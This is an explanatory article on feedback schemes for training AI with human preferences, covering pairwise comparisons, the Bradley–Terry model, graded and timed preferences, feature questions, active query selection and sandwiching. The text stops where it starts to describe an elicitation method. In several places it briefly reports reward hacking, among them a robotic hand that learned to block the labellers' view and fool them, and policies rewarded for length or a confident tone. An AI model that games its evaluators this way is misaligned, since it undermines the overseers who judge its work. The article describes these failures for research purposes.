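# Interactive feedback for training AI systems: asking, questioning and revising instead of only choosing between two outputs

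## How a choice between two outputs trains a model, and what the choice leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where they can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer or a natural movement by a robot, but cannot write a formula for one. The people who judge the outputs are called labellers. Most of them make pairwise comparisons, which means they look at two outputs and say which is better.

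Interactive feedback is a loose name for schemes in which the labeller and the system exchange more than a choice between two outputs. A labeller may also give reasons for a choice, answer questions, question the model, get help checking a claim, revise an earlier judgement, or write down what is wrong with an output. A labeller who spends five minutes on one pair of answers this way could have compared several pairs instead, so a scheme is worth using only if it gives better training per hour of human time than more comparisons would.

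### From a choice to a trained model

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards a numerical reward that a designer writes by hand. Hand-written rewards often go wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention agents that quit a game early to avoid a penalty. They trace the modern alternative to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's preferences between two attempts. The name RLHF appeared roughly ten years later.

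Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 choices they made themselves in under an hour.

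*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early attempt to extend the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

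For a chatbot the procedure runs like this:

1. The developer gives the same question to the model twice. The model picks its words partly at random, so two different answers come out. The model in training is the policy.
2. A labeller reads both answers and chooses one.
3. After thousands of choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, which should be higher for the kind of answer that labellers choose.
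4. The policy answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this step.

The developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) treats this method as a main branch of the field.

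Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives about 73%. A two-point lead gives about 88%, and a three-point lead about 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

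Training adjusts the scores so that the reward model assigns a high probability to the labellers' actual choices. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller chooses A and 1.31 when the labeller chooses B, so a less probable choice moves the scores further. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. A score of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

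To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. A clip with a three-point lead then has a predicted 91% chance of being chosen, compared with 95% under the plain formula.

Step 4 has a known danger. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the labellers' judgement, and hard training against it can push the score up while true quality falls. This is over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it by subtracting a penalty from the score:

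training reward = r(answer) - k × log(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are the answer's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the model that training started from. If k is 0.1, for example, and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the answer loses 0.23 points. The policy can still change, but moving far from the starting model is worthwhile only if it raises the score a lot.

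### Two answers about two medicines

In a made-up example, a user who takes prescription medicine P every day asks a chatbot whether it is safe to also take medicine Q for a headache. Answer A says in two sentences that it is safe at the normal dose. Answer B is three paragraphs long and includes a warning for people with weak kidneys and advice to ask a pharmacist. Four labellers compare the answers, and all of them choose B.

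Four people chose answer B over answer A for different reasons. A nurse chose it for its kidney warning and thinks A could put somebody in hospital. A copy-editor thought B was slightly better laid out and would have been almost as happy with A. A carer pictured an eighty-year-old with six prescriptions, but would have preferred A, the short answer, for a healthy twenty-year-old. A student didn't know whether either answer was medically right and chose B because it sounded careful.

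The training data now contain four identical rows: the question, B chosen, A rejected.

Without the reasons, the reward model has to infer what explains the choices. B is longer than A, has more paragraphs, contains a warning and mentions a pharmacist, and any of these would account for the four labels. More data of the same kind may not settle which explanation is right. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many different reward functions can fit even an unlimited set of human judgements. If the reward model rewards length, the policy will learn to write long answers, with or without the kidney warning. People can also focus on odd details when they compare answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated which words labellers looked at as they made their comparisons. In one example,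 about flavouring beef patties, their attention gathered on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, which was in the winning answer.

A comparison records which output the evaluator prefers but not how strongly, so the nurse's alarm and the copy-editor's mild liking count the same. Casper and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small calculation. The evaluator always values one kind of output at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merit. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, so a method that counts wins will favour it, even though the evaluator values the second kind at 4 on average, four times as much.

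The carer's choice rested on a guess about who was asking. Guessing is part of a labeller's job. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they acknowledge that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant. The label doesn't record the guess, so a reward model cannot learn from it that the best answer depends on age or other prescriptions.

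The student's label is the most troublesome because the student could not check what mattered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Casper and colleagues cite the case of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Labellers watched it in flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same on the screen as reaching for it.

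*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds this problem to the Bradley–Terry formula. A comparison can be hard because the two answers are close in quality, or because the difference is large but takes effort to see. Xing multiplies the true difference in quality by an attention factor, which is near zero when the labeller cannot detect what matters. Suppose answer B is better by three points, enough for 95% of labellers to choose it if they saw everything. If the attention factor is 0.1, the effective difference shrinks to 0.3 and only 57% choose B. A standard reward model then scores the two answers as nearly equal.

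When labellers' attention varies from pair to pair, the fitted scores can even put the answers in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three answers in which most labellers judge every pair correctly. Suppose the best answer beats each of the other two 52.5% of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 62% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the middle answer first. Xing looked for signs of such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes formed cycles that no single score can represent, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is real but small, and Xing acknowledges that mixing different voters and prompts could have caused it without any lapse of attention.

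### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two outputs has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this fact to prove how many comparisons any method must make to recover a ranking. For example, ten answers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying one order takes at least 22 comparisons.

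Real comparisons usually provide less than one bit. If the reward model already gives B a 73% chance, the label holds 0.84 bits on average, because it is partly predictable. Labeling errors remove much more information. Labels that pick the truly better answer 73% of the time carry at most about 0.16 bits about which answer that is. Labels from people who cannot see the relevant difference are as unpredictable as coin tosses and, as Xing's analysis shows, hold no information about quality. When labelers' attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better.

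Ranking several answers at once also gets around the limit only in part. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairs follow from others. When they shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together.

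### Why developers adopted comparisons all the same

Speed was one reason to ask people for comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in human time, or five hours at the US minimum wage, and that computing for the same training run cost about $25. They also collected more comparisons per hour by showing people short clips instead of the whole performances used in earlier research. Their 2017 experiments gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, with less than ten times the human time.

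Comparisons also spare labellers from having to agree on a scale. One person's seven out of ten may be another's five, and a labeller's own standard can drift over an afternoon, but both people can still say that B is better than A. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores, though in their Atari tests neither kind of label trained agents better across all the games. Judging is also easier than doing, so someone who could not write a good answer about drug interactions, or steer a robot through a backflip, may still recognise the better of two attempts.

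The Bradley–Terry formula turns many pairwise choices into a score, which reinforcement learning needs. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs marked only as chosen and rejected, even where labellers gave finer grades. Developers now use automatic checks for much of mathematics and programming. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no program can verify whether a story is engaging, and for work of that kind the reward still comes from human preference.

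### Ways to widen the channel

Dissatisfaction with the bare choice is common in recent work. *From Weights to Words* (2026) calls binary preferences "informationally sparse", and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls them ambiguous and noisy. Both turn to feedback in ordinary language. The set of things that a labeller can ask, see and say while judging is the feedback channel, and researchers have tried to widen it in several places. In the medicine example:

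- The labeller gives a fuller answer to the same question. The nurse marks B as much better and names the kidney warning. Wang and colleagues collected data in this form, with six grades of preference and a written reason of 10 to 50 words.
- The system puts questions to the labeller, such as whether B would still be better for a healthy user of twenty. It can choose the question with the highest expected information gain, the one that should most reduce uncertainty about what the person wants.
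- The labeller puts questions to the model. The student asks why kidneys matter here, and judges after hearing the reply.
- The labeller gets help with checking, for instance a critique that points out a missing warning in answer A, or a page from a reference work.
- The labeller revises. After more thought or more evidence, the copy-editor changes "slightly better" to "much better".
- The labeller writes criticism or a corrected answer, and the developer turns the text into a reward or trains the policy on it directly.

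There is evidence that the plain choice is a stronger baseline than its critics suggest. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses the data from Wang and colleagues to measure how much the choice, the grade and the written reason each help to predict which answer most labellers preferred. The choice alone supplied most of the information, and grades and reasons added only a little. Reasons were more useful for predicting how strongly a labeller felt, where they added about 0.89 bits of information. However, the choice predicts the majority preference well partly because that preference is itself a count of the choices. The four labels for answer B would score perfectly on this measure, although they mix a sound medical reason with a student's guess.

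### Four tests of a better reward signal

The reward signal is whatever scores or labels the policy trains on. Allowing more feedback than a choice between two outputs may make labelling more thoughtful or more pleasant without improving this signal. Four tests can show whether the signal improves.

When the correct answer is known, researchers can count how many labels match it. A panel of pharmacists, for example, could settle the medicine question. Christiano and colleagues could make a similar comparison in their Atari games, where a program that could read the true score gave labels as well as people. Human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program. But this test needs an answer key, and the tasks that depend most on human judgement seldom have one.

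For matters of taste and need, a good signal should predict what the same labeller will say later about new outputs, or about the same ones on another day. People's own inconsistency limits how accurate those predictions can be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough, because they come from only 75 repeated judgements. Still, the study's own reward model was 72.8% accurate on the clear preferences, which is close to the rate at which people repeated their own judgements. A person can also be consistently wrong, and a signal that perfectly predicted that person's wrong judgements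 would pass this test.

The third test is resistance to over-optimisation. Researchers keep optimising a policy against the reward model and look for the point where the score keeps rising but an independent measure of quality does not. Christiano and colleagues saw such a failure in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, but its accuracy on the early comparisons would not have revealed this, because those clips came from an agent that did not yet play this way.

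Finally, researchers can judge the trained policy itself, which is what users will interact with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this alongside checking accuracy on unseen pairs and calibration, meaning that answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning should win about 73% of the time. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since a reward model can predict choices well and still train a poor policy. But a full training run is expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that its outcome depends on many settings unrelated to the feedback. If the labellers who supplied the training data also grade the result, their blind spots affect both training and evaluation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls evaluation by the same pool of labellers "perilous" for this reason.

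### Sandwiching

Researchers need a separate experiment to study the student's difficulty in judging an answer on a subject the model handles better. In an experiment called sandwiching, people try to supervise a model that has more knowledge of a subject than they do. Experts then check the result, or researchers compare it with known answers. The name refers to the model's level of knowledge, which is between that of the supervisors and the experts.

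For the medicine question, researchers would recruit labellers without medical training and choose a model that answers questions about drug interactions better than they can. Some labellers would only compare outputs. Others would use the wider channel under study, such as questioning the model or reading a critique, but nobody could consult a pharmacist. Pharmacists would then grade the labels or the policy trained on them. If the second group's labels agreed with the pharmacists more often, the channel would have helped people judge what they could not judge alone. Researchers should also record how long each group took, since spending the same money on extra comparisons might have closed the gap.

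Casper and colleagues cite 2022 work by Samuel Bowman and others, who built tasks whose answers non-experts struggle to grade accurately. The experiment needs a subject in which some people can still answer more accurately than the model, or a reliable source has the correct answers, because otherwise nobody can do the final check.

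## Fuller answers to the same question: strength, reasons, features and groups

The nurse could take a few seconds to add that answer B is much better and that the kidney warning is the reason. For a reward model to learn from this, the developer needs a rule that connects the extra information to scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula does for a plain choice.

### Any response as a choice between options

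Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one rule for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does, from a click to a correction, as a choice from a set of options. People tend to choose the options that lead to better behaviour, but they make mistakes. The developer has to write down the options and work out what behaviour each one stands for. Then:

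P(choosing c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options]

Here r(c) is the score of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At a β of 0 the person picks at random. When the only options are answers A and B, the formula simplifies to:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β × (r(A) - r(B))))

When β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and a labeller has a 73% chance of picking an output that scores one point higher than the other. The chance is 88% for a more reliable labeller with a β of 2, and 62% for a less reliable one with a β of 0.5.

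The general formula is most useful when nobody showed the person a set of options. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so a developer can treat the act as a choice of stopping over the rest of the planned movement. Punishment can also be treated as a comparison. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, and therefore treat a punishment as comparing what the robot did with what the person expected it to do.

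Another weakness is that the developer has to guess the unseen options. Suppose the carer corrects a spelling mistake in answer A and changes nothing else. If the developer's list of possible corrections includes adding a kidney warning, the formula counts the carer's edit as evidence that the warning is worth little, even though the carer may not have thought of adding it.

### How much better

Many datasets record how strongly a labeller preferred the winning answer. Developers have mostly relied on rules of thumb to use these grades. When training the reward model for the language model Llama 2, its developers tried subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores, up to three points for "significantly better", so that the model had to score such answers further apart. The team behind the HelpSteer2 dataset made strong preferences count up to three times as much as weak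 ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that such numbers are guesses that aren't based on any account of how people choose a grade.

Their alternative learns the cut-off points between grades from the data. Let s be the score gap, r(B) - r(A), and let σ(x) stand for 1/(1 + exp(-x)). Each grade covers a stretch of the number line between two thresholds:

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold - s) - σ(lower threshold - s)

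Suppose "slightly better" starts at a gap of 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "much better" at 3, with matching thresholds on the negative side. If B scores two points higher than A, labellers will call B much better about 27% of the time, better 35% and slightly better 20%. They will call the answers equal 11% of the time and prefer A 8%. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the labellers' actual grades as probable as possible. With a single threshold at zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

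Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, both collected by Wang and colleagues, and scored them on two benchmarks. Their main version had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The older rules of thumb did best in four of the other five, so the advantage over them is modest.

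The gap was larger against a reward model that ignored the grades. On one benchmark, that model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for the graded version. In the pairs each model got wrong, the wrong answer led by an average of 3.8 points with the ungraded model and 0.5 with the graded one. Some of this reduction may be due to scale, because the method penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep all the scores closer together. On 448 new comparisons, the graded model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven grades. It came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

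People use scales differently. The nurse may keep "much better" for answers that avoid a dangerous mistake, while another labeller uses it for answers with tidy headings. Learned thresholds can correct for some errors of this kind. When the researchers moved between 25% and 100% of the labels by one grade, the benchmark average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. But they fit one set of thresholds to everybody, which cannot represent both labellers' habits.

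### Response time

Hesitation is another sign of strength, and software can record it at almost no cost. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, interpret it with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up over time with random fluctuations, and the person decides when the total reaches a boundary on one side or the other. A strong preference pushes the total quickly towards its boundary, so the choice tends to be fast as well as consistent. If v is the strength of the preference for B and b is the distance to the boundary, then:

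P(B preferred to A) = 1/(1 + exp(-2 × b × v))

So the Bradley–Terry formula is what remains of the model when nobody looks at the clock.

Response times are useful when labellers disagree. Suppose a quarter of them prefer answer B by six points and the rest prefer A by one point. B leads by 0.75 points on average, but if b is 0.5, A wins about 55% of the comparisons, and collecting more of them will not change the ranking. Under the model, the people with the strong preference also decide in a little over a third of the time the others take. Echenique and colleagues therefore weight each choice by its response time, with very fast choices counting most. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as data accumulate, even if every label comes from a different anonymous person.

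They tested the method on simulated choices and on 13,793 real ones, in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The aim was to estimate the average weight people give to money and to delay. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached 0.998. The same analysis without response times levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so choices alone were already nearly enough in this case.

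Nobody in this research timed people judging chatbot answers, and standard preference datasets do not include response times. Response times would also be harder to interpret for text, because much of the time is spent reading, and answer B is three paragraphs long. The main results also depend on all labellers being equally cautious. If the nurse deliberates over everything, her strong preferences will look weak. The student's guess may have been the fastest of the four choices, which would make it look like a strong preference.

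### Naming the feature that decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people for a reason directly. They wanted a simulated car to learn a person's preferred driving style. The person watched two drives, chose one, and then named the feature most responsible for the choice from a list of seven, such as speed or distance to other cars. The formula for the second answer has the same form as the one for choices:

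P(naming feature f) = exp(β × w(f) × d(f)) / [sum of exp(β × w × d) over all the features]

Here w(f) is how much the person cares about the feature and d(f) is how much the two drives differ on it. In the medicine example, suppose w × d is 2 for the kidney warning, 0.5 for layout and 0 for length. With a β of 1, the nurse names the warning 74% of the time, layout 16% and length 10%. Her answer therefore helps show whether she chose B for the warning or for its length, which her choice alone could not show.

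Ten people answered 20 plain queries and 20 that added the feature question. Basu and colleagues then showed them how the car would drive in ten new situations under each of the two learned rewards. Participants chose the drive learned from the richer queries 74% of the time. However, each richer query required two answers, so asking more plain comparisons in the same time might have closed some of the gap.

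A pilot study also found that people compared drives more reliably when they had to name a feature. The estimated β was 5.65, against 1.6 for plain comparisons, so people would choose a drive with a one-point lead more than 99% of the time instead of 83%. The feature question may not explain all of the improvement, because the system had also picked pairs of drives that differed in only a few respects.

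Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what the labeller leaves out. Their labellers compare two mushrooms overall and on each feature, such as colour or smell, and training weights both kinds of comparison equally. The labellers then describe in their own words which features mattered. The researchers treat every unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice and swap its values between the two mushrooms, keeping the label the same. If a labeller mentions two of six features, swapping the other four in every combination can turn one comparison into sixteen.

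In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of query, this method needed fewer comparisons than plain choices to learn accurate rewards, especially when only a few features mattered. Judging every feature separately took people longer and frustrated them more. Adding the description did not measurably increase time or frustration over plain choices, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate increase.

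A more serious difficulty is that stated reasons may not be the real ones. Peng and colleagues taught their participants a scoring rule for mushrooms, so the participants knew which features mattered. Labellers who judge chatbot answers have no such rule, and the student might well write "more accurate" about an answer chosen for its tone. Stated reasons may also be incomplete. The nurse might mention only the kidney warning although the advice to ask a pharmacist also counted, and the swapped pairs would then teach the reward model that the advice is worthless. Features are also hard to swap between two pieces of writing, and Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example.

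### Describing how the behaviour should differ

A fixed list of features restricts what people can ask for. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people teach a robot arm with phrases such as "move farther from the stove". This is narrower than free-form written criticism, because each phrase describes a change in one respect. It becomes a training signal in four steps:

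1. Before the teaching starts, the researchers collect pairs of movements, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first. Two networks learn to turn movements and phrases into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a phrase line up with the difference between the two movements.
2. A person watches one movement and types a phrase. The system adds the phrase's numbers to the movement's numbers. The result represents an imaginary, improved movement.
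3. The reward model trains on a Bradley–Terry comparison in which the improved movement beats the one the person saw.
4. It also trains on comparisons in which the improved movement beats those that other phrases would have produced. Somebody who asked for more distance could have asked for more speed, so distance was probably the more important change.

Ten people used the system to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. They gave 20 rounds of phrases and 20 rounds of comparisons. A round with phrases took 11.3% less time on average because people watched one movement instead of two, even though they had to type. They also gave higher ratings to the movements the robot learned from phrases. This suggests that phrases train the robot better per minute, but the evidence is limited because the robot chose from only 32 recorded movements and the people who taught it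 also graded it. In a survey afterwards, their scores were 23.9% higher for phrases, but eight of the ten found comparisons convenient and only six found phrases convenient.

The feedback can only use vocabulary from the first step, which in the spoon task covered speed, distance from the pan and success in picking up the spoon. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of ordinary speech that their method does not yet handle. Training also pushes every phrase towards a change of about the same size, so the system may learn the right direction but not how far to go.

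### Asking which pair is easier to compare

Labellers can express the strength of a preference without a scale. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show a labeller two pairs of robot movements. The labeller says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better movement in that pair only. If A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, the gap between the scores of A and B is probably larger. Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data, particularly on simple simulated control tasks where strength of preference matters most.

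An experiment for *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching robots from preferences, supports sparing people the pairs that are hard to compare. Participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs to be indistinguishable. When they did state a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough.

Labels on easy pairs often add little information because the reward model can already predict them. If it gives the better movement a 95% chance of winning, the label provides only about 0.29 bits. The question about ease adds some information, but the labeller has to look at four movements to give two answers. A pair can also be easy for reasons unrelated to quality. Two short answers about headache pills are easier to compare than two long ones, even if the long ones differ more in quality.

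### Comparing whole groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets one judgement cover many outputs. The software sorts short videos of a simulated robot into clusters of similar movements, sorts those into larger clusters, and displays them all on a ring-shaped chart. The labeller clicks on a cluster to play its videos, chooses two groups, removes any video that does not belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The software also suggests comparisons on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Grey lines on the chart show these suggestions, and coloured lines show the comparisons already made.

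The software then converts the judgement into ordinary pairs. Groups of eight and five videos give eight pairs, enough for every video to appear at least once. The researchers also tried all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Letting labellers explore the robot's movements is useful because the obvious comparisons can teach it the wrong behaviour. Early in training, most videos show the robot falling over. If the labeller says only that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. A labeller who can see the full range of movements can add that crawling forward is better than lying still.

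The researchers tested the interface on ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes teaching a simulated hopping robot with groups and 21 minutes with pairs. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. But the 86.7% includes pairs that the software derived from each judgement, so people did not make that many more judgements. The resulting policies are a better test of the interface. Those trained with groups earned an average true reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of ten cases. With so few participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

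Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful, but pairwise comparison as easier to use. The participant who trained the best policy called working with groups "more cognitively demanding". The 21 minutes also exclude the half hour each participant spent learning the two tools beforehand.

Kompatscher and colleagues report a larger and statistically significant gain of 69% from simulated labellers. However, the simulated labeller who explored could use the true rewards to decide which groups to compare, which no real person can do. In another simulation, every method supplied the same number of pairs. Groups without exploration then did worse than ordinary pairwise comparison, which suggests that a derived pair is less useful than one judged separately. Groups with exploration did somewhat better than pairwise comparison, but not significantly so.

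One careless judgement about two groups of eight adds eight wrong labels to the data. The method also relies on people taking in a group of videos quickly, and nobody can take in eight long answers about drug interactions that quickly. The researchers recommend using fewer than 200 videos at a time and doubt that their design would work for the much larger range of outputs from a language model.

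### When the model of the labeller is wrong

All these formulas make assumptions about people, such as how reliable they are or which options they considered. Some wrong assumptions do little damage. Basu and colleagues simulated people who were better or worse at naming the deciding feature than the system expected. At worst, the results were about as good as with plain comparisons, and at best about as good as with perfect answers.

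Another of their experiments had worse results. They let simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question, and after 40 queries the probability the system gave to the true reward rose from 0.012 to 0.016. They then gave the system a model of when people would say this, to help it avoid wasted questions. The probability fell to 0.003, about what plain comparisons achieved, even though the model matched the simulated people exactly. The researchers suspect the model interfered with how the system chose its questions.

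Combining several kinds of feedback also risks counting the same evidence twice. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of a person's responses together, which is correct only if each response is separate evidence about the scores. Suppose the student's choice of B raises the probability that labellers value thoroughness from 50% to 73%, and the student then writes "more thorough" as the reason. If the developer treats the reason as equally strong new evidence, the probability rises to 88%. It should stay at 73% if the student was only justifying a choice already made.

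## Questions the system puts to the labeller

The student who chose the longer answer and then wrote "more thorough" gave the reward model almost no new information. A system that could choose its own questions might have asked whether a short answer with the kidney warning would have been better. Elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or showing them selected cases. To do this well, a system has to estimate how much it will learn from a reply before asking a question.

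### Expected information gain

The usual estimate of how useful a question will be is its expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Lindley wanted to measure how informative an experiment is, and the same measure applies here because asking a labeller a question is a small experiment.

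The calculation starts from a list of hypotheses about what the person wants, each with a probability. The uncertainty in any such list, in bits, is:

uncertainty = -[sum of p × log2(p) over all the possibilities]

Four equally likely hypotheses give 2 bits. The value of a question is then:

expected information gain = uncertainty in the answer - part due to noise

The noise is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the system knew exactly what the person wanted, because people misread questions, make mistakes, or have no settled view. Subtracting the noise from the total uncertainty about the answer gives the average drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses of what the person wants.

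Suppose a labeller has chosen answer B about the two medicines, and the system considers four reasons equally likely: the kidney warning, the advice to ask a pharmacist, the length, or the tidy layout. It could ask one of these:

- A comparison that splits the hypotheses one against three. One answer is short and plain but has the kidney warning. The other is long and tidy and recommends a pharmacist, but has no warning. Only somebody who cares most about the warning picks the short one. Without noise, the gain is 0.81 bits.
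- A comparison that splits them evenly. The short answer now has both the warning and the pharmacist advice, and the long, tidy one has neither. The gain is 1 bit, the limit for a comparison.
- An open question, "What mattered most to you?" If the reply always names the true reason, it separates all four hypotheses and the gain is 2 bits.

Now suppose labellers answer wrongly 10% of the time, and their wrong answers to the open question are spread equally over the other three reasons.

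| Question | Uncertainty in the answer | Part due to noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, one against three | 0.88 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Comparison, two against two | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Open question | 2.00 bits | 0.63 bits | 1.37 bits |

The open question still provides the most information, but it takes longer to answer. If a comparison takes 20 seconds and a typed reply takes a minute, two well-chosen comparisons provide 1.06 bits in 40 seconds, a slightly better rate than the open question's 1.37 bits in 60. The open question would have the better rate if people could answer it in under about 50 seconds. If they misreported their reasons 30% of the time, it would provide only 0.64 bits, and its rate would be far lower than that of the comparisons. However, a typed reply can reveal a fifth reason that was not on the list, and the formula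 does not include that benefit.

If a system looked for questions whose answers it could not predict, without subtracting the noise, it might show the labeller two copies of the same output, since the choice between them would be random. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a university course, describe the aim as "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer". *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person is European might have 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.17 is noise. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of them are noise, because the answer would be unclear even if the system knew who the person was.

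### Choosing which outputs to compare

A developer can apply this idea through active query selection, in which the labeller still makes pairwise comparisons but the system selects the pairs. According to Stanford's slides, this could cut labelling costs by 80%, and the gains should be largest when the developer can afford fewer than 10,000 labels and has a large, varied pool to choose from.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter language model with a system that chooses which answers the labeller compares. Their reward model ends in several small networks instead of one, so that it can represent uncertainty about its scores. The language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the system uses this uncertainty to choose two for comparison. It updates both models after every 64 prompts. With fewer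 than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method in the comparison collected all its labels before training began, so it never received labels on the improved policy's answers. The experiment also replaced human labellers with a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. This model made its choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning system also assumes, whereas real labellers follow it less closely. Even so, the result raises the standard for every richer kind of feedback. Five minutes of questioning should be judged against five minutes of well-chosen comparisons, which may be far more useful than random ones.

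### An interview by GPT-4

Choosing between existing outputs limits what a system can ask. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model write the questions itself. They called the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and it works like this:

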